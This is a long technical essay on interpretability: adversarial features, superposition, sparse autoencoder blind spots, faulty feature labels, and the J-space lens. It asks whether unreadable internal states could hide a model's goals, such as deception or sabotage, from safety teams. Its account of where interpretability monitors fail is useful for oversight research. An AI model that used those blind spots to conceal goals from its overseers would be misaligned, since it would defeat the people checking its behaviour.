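It is robust if this remains true after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

The feature "has ears" should be both useful and robust, because an attacker can't remove a cat's ears with a change too small to see. A faint texture might be useful but not robust.

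To show that such fragile features exist, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabeled to any human. They might take a photograph of a dog, alter it imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". They did this throughout the training set, choosing the new labels at random. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

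On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% for one trained normally and 10% for guessing. On a selection of larger photographs it was 87.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for one trained normally. The researchers also tried a harder version, in which they gave every photograph of one class the label of the next, so that whatever people could see in the training photographs consistently indicated the wrong class. The classifiers were still 43.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% accurate on the larger photographs. The imperceptible changes must have contained information about what cats and dogs look like in real photographs.

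Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful to how it works as long as the classifier relies on features people can't interpret. A team that counted only interpretable features would miss part of why the classifier is so accurate.

Later research has narrowed this result without overturning it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made sets of images that contained only the fragile features and trained networks on them in several ways. On one dataset, a network trained with ordinary labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with normal photographs, while a network that learned by matching altered copies of the same image kept only 7.4%. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile features as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This is a good reason to doubt that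 the features capture anything deep about cats, but not to doubt that ordinary classifiers use them.

Some adversarial examples, however, are glitches. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result and then checked whether attacks on one network also affected identically trained copies. When they flipped, cropped or slightly rotated images from attacks designed not to affect the copies, the classifier returned to the right answer about 86% of the time. Ordinary attacks survived the same changes about 95% of the time. An adversarial example is therefore evidence of a real but unnoticed pattern only if it also works on other networks.

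People may also be able to perceive some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people shown certain adversarial images agreed with the machine's labels more often than expected by chance. It also raises the question of whether people would use the fragile features in their own categories if they could recognise them.

The photograph classifiers in these experiments rely on predictive patterns that people don't perceive, so a list of perceptible features would be incomplete. The patterns may still be easy to understand. People can't see ultraviolet light, for example, but they can measure and describe it. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about language models.

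### Do different learners end up with the same concepts?

One reason to expect models to share our concepts is that they learn about the same world. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed this idea into the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that some ways of summarising the world are so useful that almost any capable learner will find them. For example, a gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure capture most of what matters from a distance. Any learner that needs to predict how gases behave will probably arrive at something like those two quantities.

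AlphaZero gives the hypothesis some support. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. Many of these concepts became detectable at about the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

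The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the concepts that capable learners will eventually find, and people may not have found them all yet. People built steam engines for more than a century before anyone had the concept of entropy, which may be a natural abstraction. A model that has more data than any person, or that can keep track of more at once, might find such a concept before people do. The hypothesis is therefore a better reason to think that people could learn a model's concepts than to think that they already have them.

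*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even if one network learns from images and another from text, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers can test this by giving photographs to one network and the matching captions to another, then measuring whether the two networks arrange the items in similar ways.

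*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that common measures of similarity between networks' representations make large networks look more alike than they are. Some of these measures compare how each network arranges the whole set of items. With n items and d numbers per activation, two unrelated networks can get a similarity score of roughly d/n by chance, so wider networks look more similar even if they have nothing in common.

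Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of finding a good match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items so that photographs no longer matched their captions. After each shuffle, they recalculated the similarity, including the step that picks the best pair of layers, and they counted only similarity beyond what shuffling usually produced. This correction removed most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement.

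Agreement about nearest neighbours survived. For each item, the researchers listed its nearest neighbours in both networks and counted how many appeared on both lists. Chance affects this measure much less. With ten neighbours and 1,000 items, unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours. The real networks still matched significantly on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

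Two networks can place the same inputs close together without using the same concepts. For example, if both group photographs of huskies, one may be responding to the dogs and the other to the snow behind them. Or both may be responding to the snow, in which case a researcher who assumes that they share the concept *husky* would be wrong about both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that similarity alone doesn't determine what a representation is about, and suggests looking at how networks use their representations in tasks.

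Agreement between networks does not show that they agree with people. Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool one network, often fool separately trained networks too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on photographs that looked mislabelled to humans. The designs that learned most from those photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. We would expect this if different networks learn many of the same patterns that people can't perceive.

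Agreement between an image network and a text network is somewhat better evidence, since people wrote the text. If a text network groups captions about dogs together and an image network groups the matching photographs together, the image network is probably sensitive to something people care about. But a caption includes only what its writer noticed and thought worth writing down, so the comparison can't show whether the image network also makes distinctions that no caption includes.

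### Can people learn a strange concept?

If a model uses a concept that people lack, they may still be able to learn it. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for machine concepts, which assumes that people often can. A word gives people something to attach examples to and a way to correct each other's use of it. In their demonstrations, however, they gave a model new words for controlling the length and variety of its replies, which are concepts everyone already understands. Teaching a model words for human concepts is useful, but it doesn't show that people can learn concepts only the model has.

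The grandmasters learned from examples without having a word for what they learned. Schut and colleagues note that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like existing concepts, so a new concept may need a new term. But a new term adds understanding only if someone can use it to predict when the feature it names will be active and what that feature will do. A team could call an unexplained feature "blick" and write "the model is being blick" in every report without being able to predict either.

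A recent result in mathematics is more encouraging. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial map from lists of n complex numbers to lists of n complex numbers can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed globally. In July 2026, mathematicians working with the AI system Claude Fable disproved it for three or more dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the three-dimensional counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

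The counterexample is easy to verify but looked very strange. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains that a map of this kind is locally reversible only if a quantity called the determinant is constant. For polynomials of this size, one would expect this to require 1,329 unwanted coefficients to vanish, but three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each). Yet all the unwanted terms cancel, and the map can't be reversed globally because it sends three different points to the same place.

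Tao's post appeared the day after the announcement of the counterexample, and it makes most of the strangeness disappear. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one and the result is a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them could have come from the linear factor, so there are three ways to undo the multiplication. That is why the map can't be reversed globally. But if the linear factor's root is different from the other two, a small change to the cubic won't mix them up, so one can still undo the multiplication locally. (This also requires a rule that fixes how the factors are scaled.)

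The polynomials in this construction form a space with too many dimensions. The last step is to take a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional complex space. Tao verifies the equivalence by calculation but doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Mathematicians could therefore understand most of a very surprising AI discovery using ideas they already had, such as roots and factors. Tao also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations, so models may help people understand what other models find. But mathematicians explained the counterexample, not the internal states that led Fable to it. The geometric account came later, and Fable may have reached the formula by a different route. Mathematicians also had an exact object to work backwards from, which interpretability researchers usually don't have when they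 find an unexplained feature.

### What would settle the question

One well-tested case would show that some trained model uses a concept people lack, and AlphaZero comes close. Researchers could strengthen that case by repeating the grandmaster study with a comparison group that studies unrelated AlphaZero positions. They could also remove a new concept's direction from the network and check whether AlphaZero stops finding the moves that depend on it. If it did, and the grandmasters who studied the concept improved much more than the comparison group, it would be hard to deny that AlphaZero had been using a concept the grandmasters had to learn.

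A similar test for language models would start with any representation that has large, repeatable effects on behaviour, so that the search isn't limited to what people can already name. Volunteers would use the best available description of the representation to predict, on new inputs, when it was active and what it would do. If they failed, researchers would coin a word for it and teach them the word through examples, while another group studied examples of something unrelated. If only the volunteers who had learned the word could then predict well, the model had been using a concept that they lacked but could learn.

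Suppose instead that the volunteers were still guessing after months of practice, while a small network quickly learned to make the same predictions from the same examples. That would be good evidence of an untranslatable representation, but not proof, because a better teacher might still succeed.

To show that a model uses no concepts that people lack, researchers would have to account for everything important that it does. They could describe each of its representations in existing human terms, replace the representation with the activity a person would predict from that description, and run the model. If it wrote software, planned and deceived as well as before, very little of its behavior would be left to explain with unfamiliar concepts.

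## How superposition hides content from a readable list

A model can be unreadable even if people already understand every concept it uses. For example, a network may mix its representations of deception and medicine with so many others that nobody looking at its activations can find either one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

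### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. Each network took a list of made-up feature values x, compressed it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tried to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the activation h points along each direction. The term b is a learned adjustment for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers varied how often the features were inactive, because most features of real text are rare (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example).

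Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features. If the features are always active, the network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important and doesn't represent the rest. If each feature is inactive 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% inactivity, it stores all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

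The five features could be cooking, deception, football, medicine and chess, in that order around the circle. A feature active at strength 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to each neighbour's reading and cos 144° = −0.81 to each of the other two readings.

| Feature | Only deception active | Deception and medicine active |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| Deception | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Football | 0.31 | 0.62 |
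| Medicine | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chess | −0.81 | −0.50 |

When only deception is active, the network can remove the false readings. Adding −0.31 cancels those on the neighbours, ReLU removes the negative ones, and deception remains at 0.69. When medicine is active too, the same steps remove both deception and medicine and leave football at 0.31. A passage about a doctor lying to a patient now looks like a passage about football. No other filter could recover the two active features, because their directions add up to exactly the activation that football alone would produce at a strength of 0.62.

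The network can tolerate such collisions if they are rare. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, that falls to about 0.1%.

Elhage and colleagues explain the trade-off by starting with a network that has no ReLU. Its training roughly minimises

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where I is a feature's importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of overlap, or interference. In this network it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. ReLU changes the balance because it makes negative overlaps harmless whenever only one feature is active.

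In the pentagon, a collision prevents both the network and a safety team reading the activation from detecting the doctor's lie. A more worrying possibility in large models is that the model can tell its features apart but researchers don't know which directions to read.

### Why there is room for so many

A space with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. As *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Large overlaps are extremely unlikely, since the chance of an overlap greater than δ is at most 2e^(−dδ²/2).

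N random directions form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below e^(dδ²/4), we should expect fewer than one pair to overlap by more than δ. Some choice of N directions must therefore have no such pair. Because d is in the exponent, doubling the number of dimensions squares this limit on N. With 10,000 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.1, which keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, there is room for at least e^25, or about 72 billion, directions.

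A model doesn't have to use all that room, and it couldn't use much of it at once. If 100 features are active at strength 1, random overlaps of 0.01 typically add up to an error of about 0.1 on every inactive feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes storing features as directions from reading them back with a linear formula. Storing features doesn't guarantee that a linear formula can read them, but both are possible for exponentially many features. Superposition alone therefore needn't make any feature permanently unreadable. Some stored features may still need a nonlinear decoder, a case that *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines separately, and a linear probe could miss them.

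The amount of superposition in a large model is harder to show. Researchers often find neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two features on perpendicular directions that are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, yet rotating back recovers them perfectly. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations contain far fewer numbers. That is better evidence, but researchers choose the size of the dictionary they use to extract features before they train it, so its size isn't a count of the model's own features.

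Overlap can also make two features appear to influence each other when they don't, because their directions overlap with those of other features that do. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these false connections interference weights. They consider them a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining how it works in general. Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to work out which connections were real.

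### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. In the usual version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

where x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, z is the long list of entries and S is a penalty for using many of them. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Neither term measures whether an entry means anything to people or whether the model uses it.

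The remainder, x − x̂, can be large. Researchers can judge its importance by running a model on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In the much smaller GPT-2, performance fell by 10% when the autoencoder was trained on text for the task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

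Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what this remainder contains. It would be of little concern if it were random noise. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, fitted a linear formula to predict the remainder from the original activation, and tested it on held-out activations. The formula predicted about half of the remainder, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. The remainder's size was easier to predict, with a similar formula explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation.

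The autoencoders were failing to learn whole regions of the activation space, not just making everything slightly too small. The rebuilt activations were about 10% too short, but if shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine of 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

Larger dictionaries are less likely to fix the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict. As the dictionaries grew with the number of active entries held fixed, this part stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers and may have shrunk a little in others. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder on this part alone, it left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the unpredictable part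 contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could capture. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

Nothing in the remainder has an entry that anyone could label, so the legibility definition excludes all of it, including any familiar concepts.

### Splitting, absorption and the choice of units

Making a dictionary larger also changes the features it contains. A small dictionary may have one feature for cats, while a larger one has separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. Both dictionaries could be accurate at different levels of detail, so splitting isn't necessarily a fault.

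Feature absorption is more misleading. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of an entry that seems to mean "begins with e" but doesn't activate on "elephant", which has its own entry. This happens because the training objective favors fewer active entries, and a single "elephant" entry that includes the first-letter information can rebuild the activation as well as both entries together. Researchers who relied on the "begins with e" entry would wrongly conclude that the model had lost that information. A "deception" entry could likewise fail to activate on insurance fraud because a more specific entry had absorbed the deception.

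These would be problems of calibration if there were one correct dictionary, but the experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) suggest that sparse autoencoders don't find one. Leask inserted features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some merely replaced existing features, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Leask also trained another sparse autoencoder on the large dictionary's directions. Many of them broke down into combinations of simpler features, as a feature for Marie Curie might break down into science, Poland and fame, so the large dictionary contained entries that weren't basic. Leask recommends looking for other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

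Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model truly uses.

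More recent evidence makes this result look less alarming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions, while each of the others contributes little. Many of the unstable features are also different descriptions of the same thing. Two runs may find the same plane in the activation space but describe it with different directions, so the plane is reproducible even though no entry in either dictionary is. Since researchers usually write a gloss for each entry, they may describe the individual directions and miss the plane.

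### Shapes that single directions miss

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around one circle and the months around another. A single direction can't represent this arrangement. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a direction pointing at Monday gives a reading of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so someone reading only that direction couldn't tell Tuesday from Sunday.

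Some groups of directions break down into separate features, so they don't count as one multidimensional feature. Latitude and longitude break down because they can vary independently, and a set of dog breeds does because only one breed applies at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes will break it down in either of these ways. The circle of days nearly meets this standard.

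They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. The researchers located the plane containing the circle, moved the activation from one day's position to another's, and replaced everything outside that plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a question about the other day.

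GPT-2 also had the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the questions about days and 10 of those about months. So a model can have a readable structure without being able to use it for the obvious purpose.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes of this kind, and they couldn't say whether such shapes were rare or their search was weak. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, suggests that the search was at least part of the problem. A *manifold* is a curved structure, such as a line or surface, on which nearby points have similar meanings. The researchers found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including temperature, age, colour and years. When they moved activations gradually along a manifold, the model's answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model was using it.

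Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the same layer and kept only those that accounted for more than 85% of the variation. Ideally, an autoencoder would use a small, fixed group of entries for each manifold, but all five types spread each manifold over many partly redundant entries, which the researchers call dilution. To represent years, most of the autoencoders learned some entries for the decade and others for the last digit, which activated every ten years. Someone who found a last-digit entry might accurately describe it as "years ending in 7" and never discover that the model represented time continuously.

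Dilution would also help explain why changing one feature often has erratic effects, since the change can push an activation off the curve and into a region that the model's activations don't normally reach. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a related pattern in Llama 2 7B across 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Adding a direction to the activations changed a behaviour more reliably when examples with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along that direction. Braun concludes that a straight line approximates some behaviours poorly. The evidence is a correlation, and loosely defined behaviours might produce the same pattern. But Braun also found that different prompts gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour and that these worked about equally well, which is another reason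 to doubt that each behaviour has one correct direction.

### Readable features that do nothing

A list of readable features can omit something the model uses, but it can also include things the model doesn't use. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found this in tiny language models in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained the models on three artificial languages, which were matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. Because they wrote the rules of these languages, they knew which properties a model should track.

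The autoencoders found many of those properties. In the arithmetic language, one feature activated exactly when the model needed one more expression to complete the sequence. Menon and colleagues tested whether this apparent counter controlled when the model stopped. They gave the model unfinished sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions, and fixed the feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum. In every case the model still wrote exactly the right number. Changing a feature for adjectives in the English fragment also had no effect on the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives or on the share of grammatical sentences.

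The models clearly had the information, since more than 99% of their output followed the rules. Perhaps other entries also carried it, so changing one made no difference. Either way, the description of the feature was wrong about what it did, even though it was accurate about when the feature was active.

Menon and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a third term to the autoencoder's training objective, which rewarded entries whose changes had predictable effects on the output. The new adjective feature made nouns more likely to follow, as the grammar required, although large changes to it made the sentences ungrammatical. The fix didn't work for the brackets or the arithmetic. The models studied were two-layer models of artificial languages, so they are weak evidence about how often the problem occurs in large models. The results still show that an autoencoder can find a highly readable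 feature with no detectable effect, even in a model so simple that researchers know what it should compute.

### A definition that changes with the tool

Together, these results create a problem for the legibility definition even if models have no strange concepts. People can interpret a state only after some method has picked it out. There are many such methods for the same network, and which states are readable depends partly on the method used.

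Sharkey and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on the general text used to build a language model usually have no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts do. Suppose one team studies a chatbot with the first kind of autoencoder and another team studies the same chatbot with the second kind. If they apply the legibility definition using only these tools, only the second team can count the chatbot's inclination to refuse as a candidate goal, even though the chatbot refuses the same requests in both cases.

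Small technical choices can matter just as much. In Menon and colleagues' arithmetic language, one type of autoencoder reconstructed activations well enough that the model still wrote valid expressions 99.88% of the time. Rescaling the autoencoder's inputs and outputs reduced that figure to zero.

Counting a state if *any* method makes it readable, as a defender might propose, would remove the dependence on one laboratory's tools but include too many states. An activation space can be divided up in endless ways, and people can label features even in networks with random weights. Requiring that the model also use the state would exclude some of these, but then states would be selected by their causal role, and readability would only remove some of those selected.

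Alternatively, the defender could name one official method, but there is no agreed basis for choosing it. Sparsity was meant to stand in for interpretability, but it can make features less faithful to their descriptions, as happens in absorption. The sparsest possible dictionary would have one entry for each activation in its training data.

Researchers using the causal-role definition still have to choose units, because testing a state means deciding where to intervene. But an intervention can show that they chose badly. Moving an activation from Monday to Thursday in the right plane shifts the model's answer by three days, while moving it in an irrelevant plane doesn't. A behavioural definition avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require dividing up the activations.

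### Will better tools close the gap?

A defender's best reply is that these problems come from immature technology. If better tools eventually make everything important readable, the choice of definition will matter less and less.

Mathematicians have known for decades that a compressed signal can often be recovered exactly if most of its components are zero, so content in superposition isn't lost in principle. The recent finding that stable features carry most of the useful information is also encouraging. Bhalla and colleagues reassembled some of the manifolds that their autoencoders had broken up. They looked for entries that tended to activate together, or to exclude one another, after allowing for how common each entry was. Without any labels, this method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a manifold that nobody had identified before,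 which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. The concept was familiar and had been hidden only because no single entry stood for it.

But the same researchers call this regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". It works poorly on entries that respond to several things at once, and it can only regroup the pieces the autoencoder has produced. All five types of autoencoder they tested, including recent designs, diluted the manifolds. No one has shown that the persistent part of the reconstruction error disappears with newer methods, although the main measurements date from 2024. Tools now recover more ordinary content than they used to, but there's no good estimate of how much they still miss.

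The reply also contradicts the legibility definition. Better tools can find a model's remaining goals only if those goals exist before anyone can read them, and under that definition, they don't.

Because the results depend on the tools, a safety team's report that "we found no feature for sabotage" means little unless it also gives the size of the dictionary, the text used to train it and the share of the activation it failed to rebuild. The team could also repeat the search with a different random start and with a method that looks for groups of entries. A different result would show that the first one depended partly on the dictionary.

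## How much internal activity can be put into words

Even a complete dictionary of features would be a list of directions, and someone would still have to describe what each one represents. Large dictionaries have millions of entries, so language models write most of the descriptions.

### Glosses for single features

To score a gloss, researchers usually have a model use it to predict how active the feature will be at each word of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. No particular score makes a gloss adequate, so the number of features that score poorly depends on the cutoff researchers choose. A good score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because features from networks with random weights can score about as well as features from trained ones.

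The score also depends on the test passages. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined features from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One had the gloss "references to coffee", but it activated on the token "coff", including in "coffin". If 97% of the token's appearances in the test passages were in "coffee" and the rest were in "coffin", the gloss would score very well. But when the researchers suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket".

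Other labels were wrong in similar ways. A feature labelled "Morocco" also activated on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as exposure to hazards activated on a photographer's exposure settings. A feature labelled as climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. A labeller shown only the passages where the feature was most active could easily make this last mistake.

Features with similar glosses also did not reliably behave alike. One layer had five features whose glosses mentioned coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each gloss and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. Only two of the five lists drew the strongest response from the feature they were written for. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own.

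The researchers chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell how common such errors are. They also found features with accurate labels. One coffee feature responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Most of the bad labels would be easy to fix. For example, "the letters c-o-f-f" describes the coffin feature well. Errors like these suggest that researchers have described less of a model than their labels imply, but they give little reason to think that the features can't be described.

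### Starting from the words

The Jacobian lens, the tool behind the spider experiment, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the words a model can say and looks for the internal directions that lead to them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compute one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

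Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative records how much each number in the last layer changes when someone nudges each number in the earlier activation. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 samples of text. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

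where W_U is the model's own final multiplication, which gives every token a score. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single average step.

Averaging over many texts is meant to remove effects that occur only in particular contexts. In a question about a spider's legs, nudging the "spider" pattern makes the model more likely to say "8". In most other texts it doesn't, so averaging largely removes this effect and leaves the tendency to say "spider".

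The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, typically up to 25, and no negative amounts. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be built within these limits. In a plane with a limit of one direction, it would be a few rays from the origin, and most of the plane would lie outside it. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that point.

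In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly show the next token in the last few. In the layers between, about 25 token directions are typically active at once. After subtracting what random directions would explain, these directions together never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of them are related. After the model had read only the word "shark", its readout also included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any time across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer.

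### Why a small share of the variance can matter

Variance measures how much the model's internal activity varies, which is different from how much the model relies on that activity. It therefore doesn't show that at least nine-tenths of the model's thinking can't be put into words.

Suppose an activation contains just two numbers. The first, a, is equally likely to be 3 or −3, and the second, b, is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Their variances are 9 and 1, so b has 10% of the total. The next layer computes

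y = u·a + v·b

and the model refuses a request whenever y is negative. If u = 0 and v = 1, then b decides every refusal and a makes no difference. If u = 1 and v = 0, then a decides everything. The activations are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which number mattered by measuring their variances. They would have to know u and v, or change a and b and see what happened.

Gurnee and colleagues measured something like u and v in the real model. They found that the next layer amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. If a part with 7% of the variance were amplified ten times as strongly as the rest, it would supply about 88% of the variance in the result (700 parts out of 793). Real layers are more complicated, but this example shows how little we can infer from the 10% figure alone.

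### What the sayable part does

The researchers therefore tested the two parts separately. To get a vector for a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of such a vector typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance.

They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space parts, 5% when they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size, and 88% when they swapped the lens directions themselves.

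These results are less surprising than they look, because the researchers built the lens from effects on what the model says. A test of reasoning is more informative. The model answered questions that depended on an unspoken step, such as working out that a description referred to China before answering a question about that country. The researchers made a probe for each unspoken idea without using the lens, and the J-space part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. When they swapped this part, the model gave the answer for the substituted idea on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, but on only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value in every layer.

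So the remainder affected the model's answers, but mostly by changing the J-space part first. This is encouraging for anyone who reads the J-space, since information that starts outside it may enter it before affecting an answer.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and choose the right option on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But it did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on trivia questions without options, and its translations and summaries suffered too. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could write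 down what it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

This gives considerable support to the view that only readable states should count. Planning in several silent steps, the kind of thinking that most worries safety researchers, seems to depend on content that the model could put into words.

### What the model does without the words

Other experiments, however, suggest that some of a model's processing does not rely on the representations that can be read out as words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout during both tasks, although the model needed that representation only to answer the questions.

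The model sometimes uses information without the corresponding word appearing in the readout. It used a count of the characters to break lines of text at the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readout until the researchers asked how long the line was. It could also correctly supply an adjective as the next word, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked what part of speech was coming. In both cases the model already had the information, and the question determined whether it took a form the model could report.

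The readout can also include words that don't reflect the model's beliefs. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout, but the output of a separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely changed. Someone who treated the readout as a list of the model's beliefs would wrongly conclude that the model had mistaken the JavaScript for Python.

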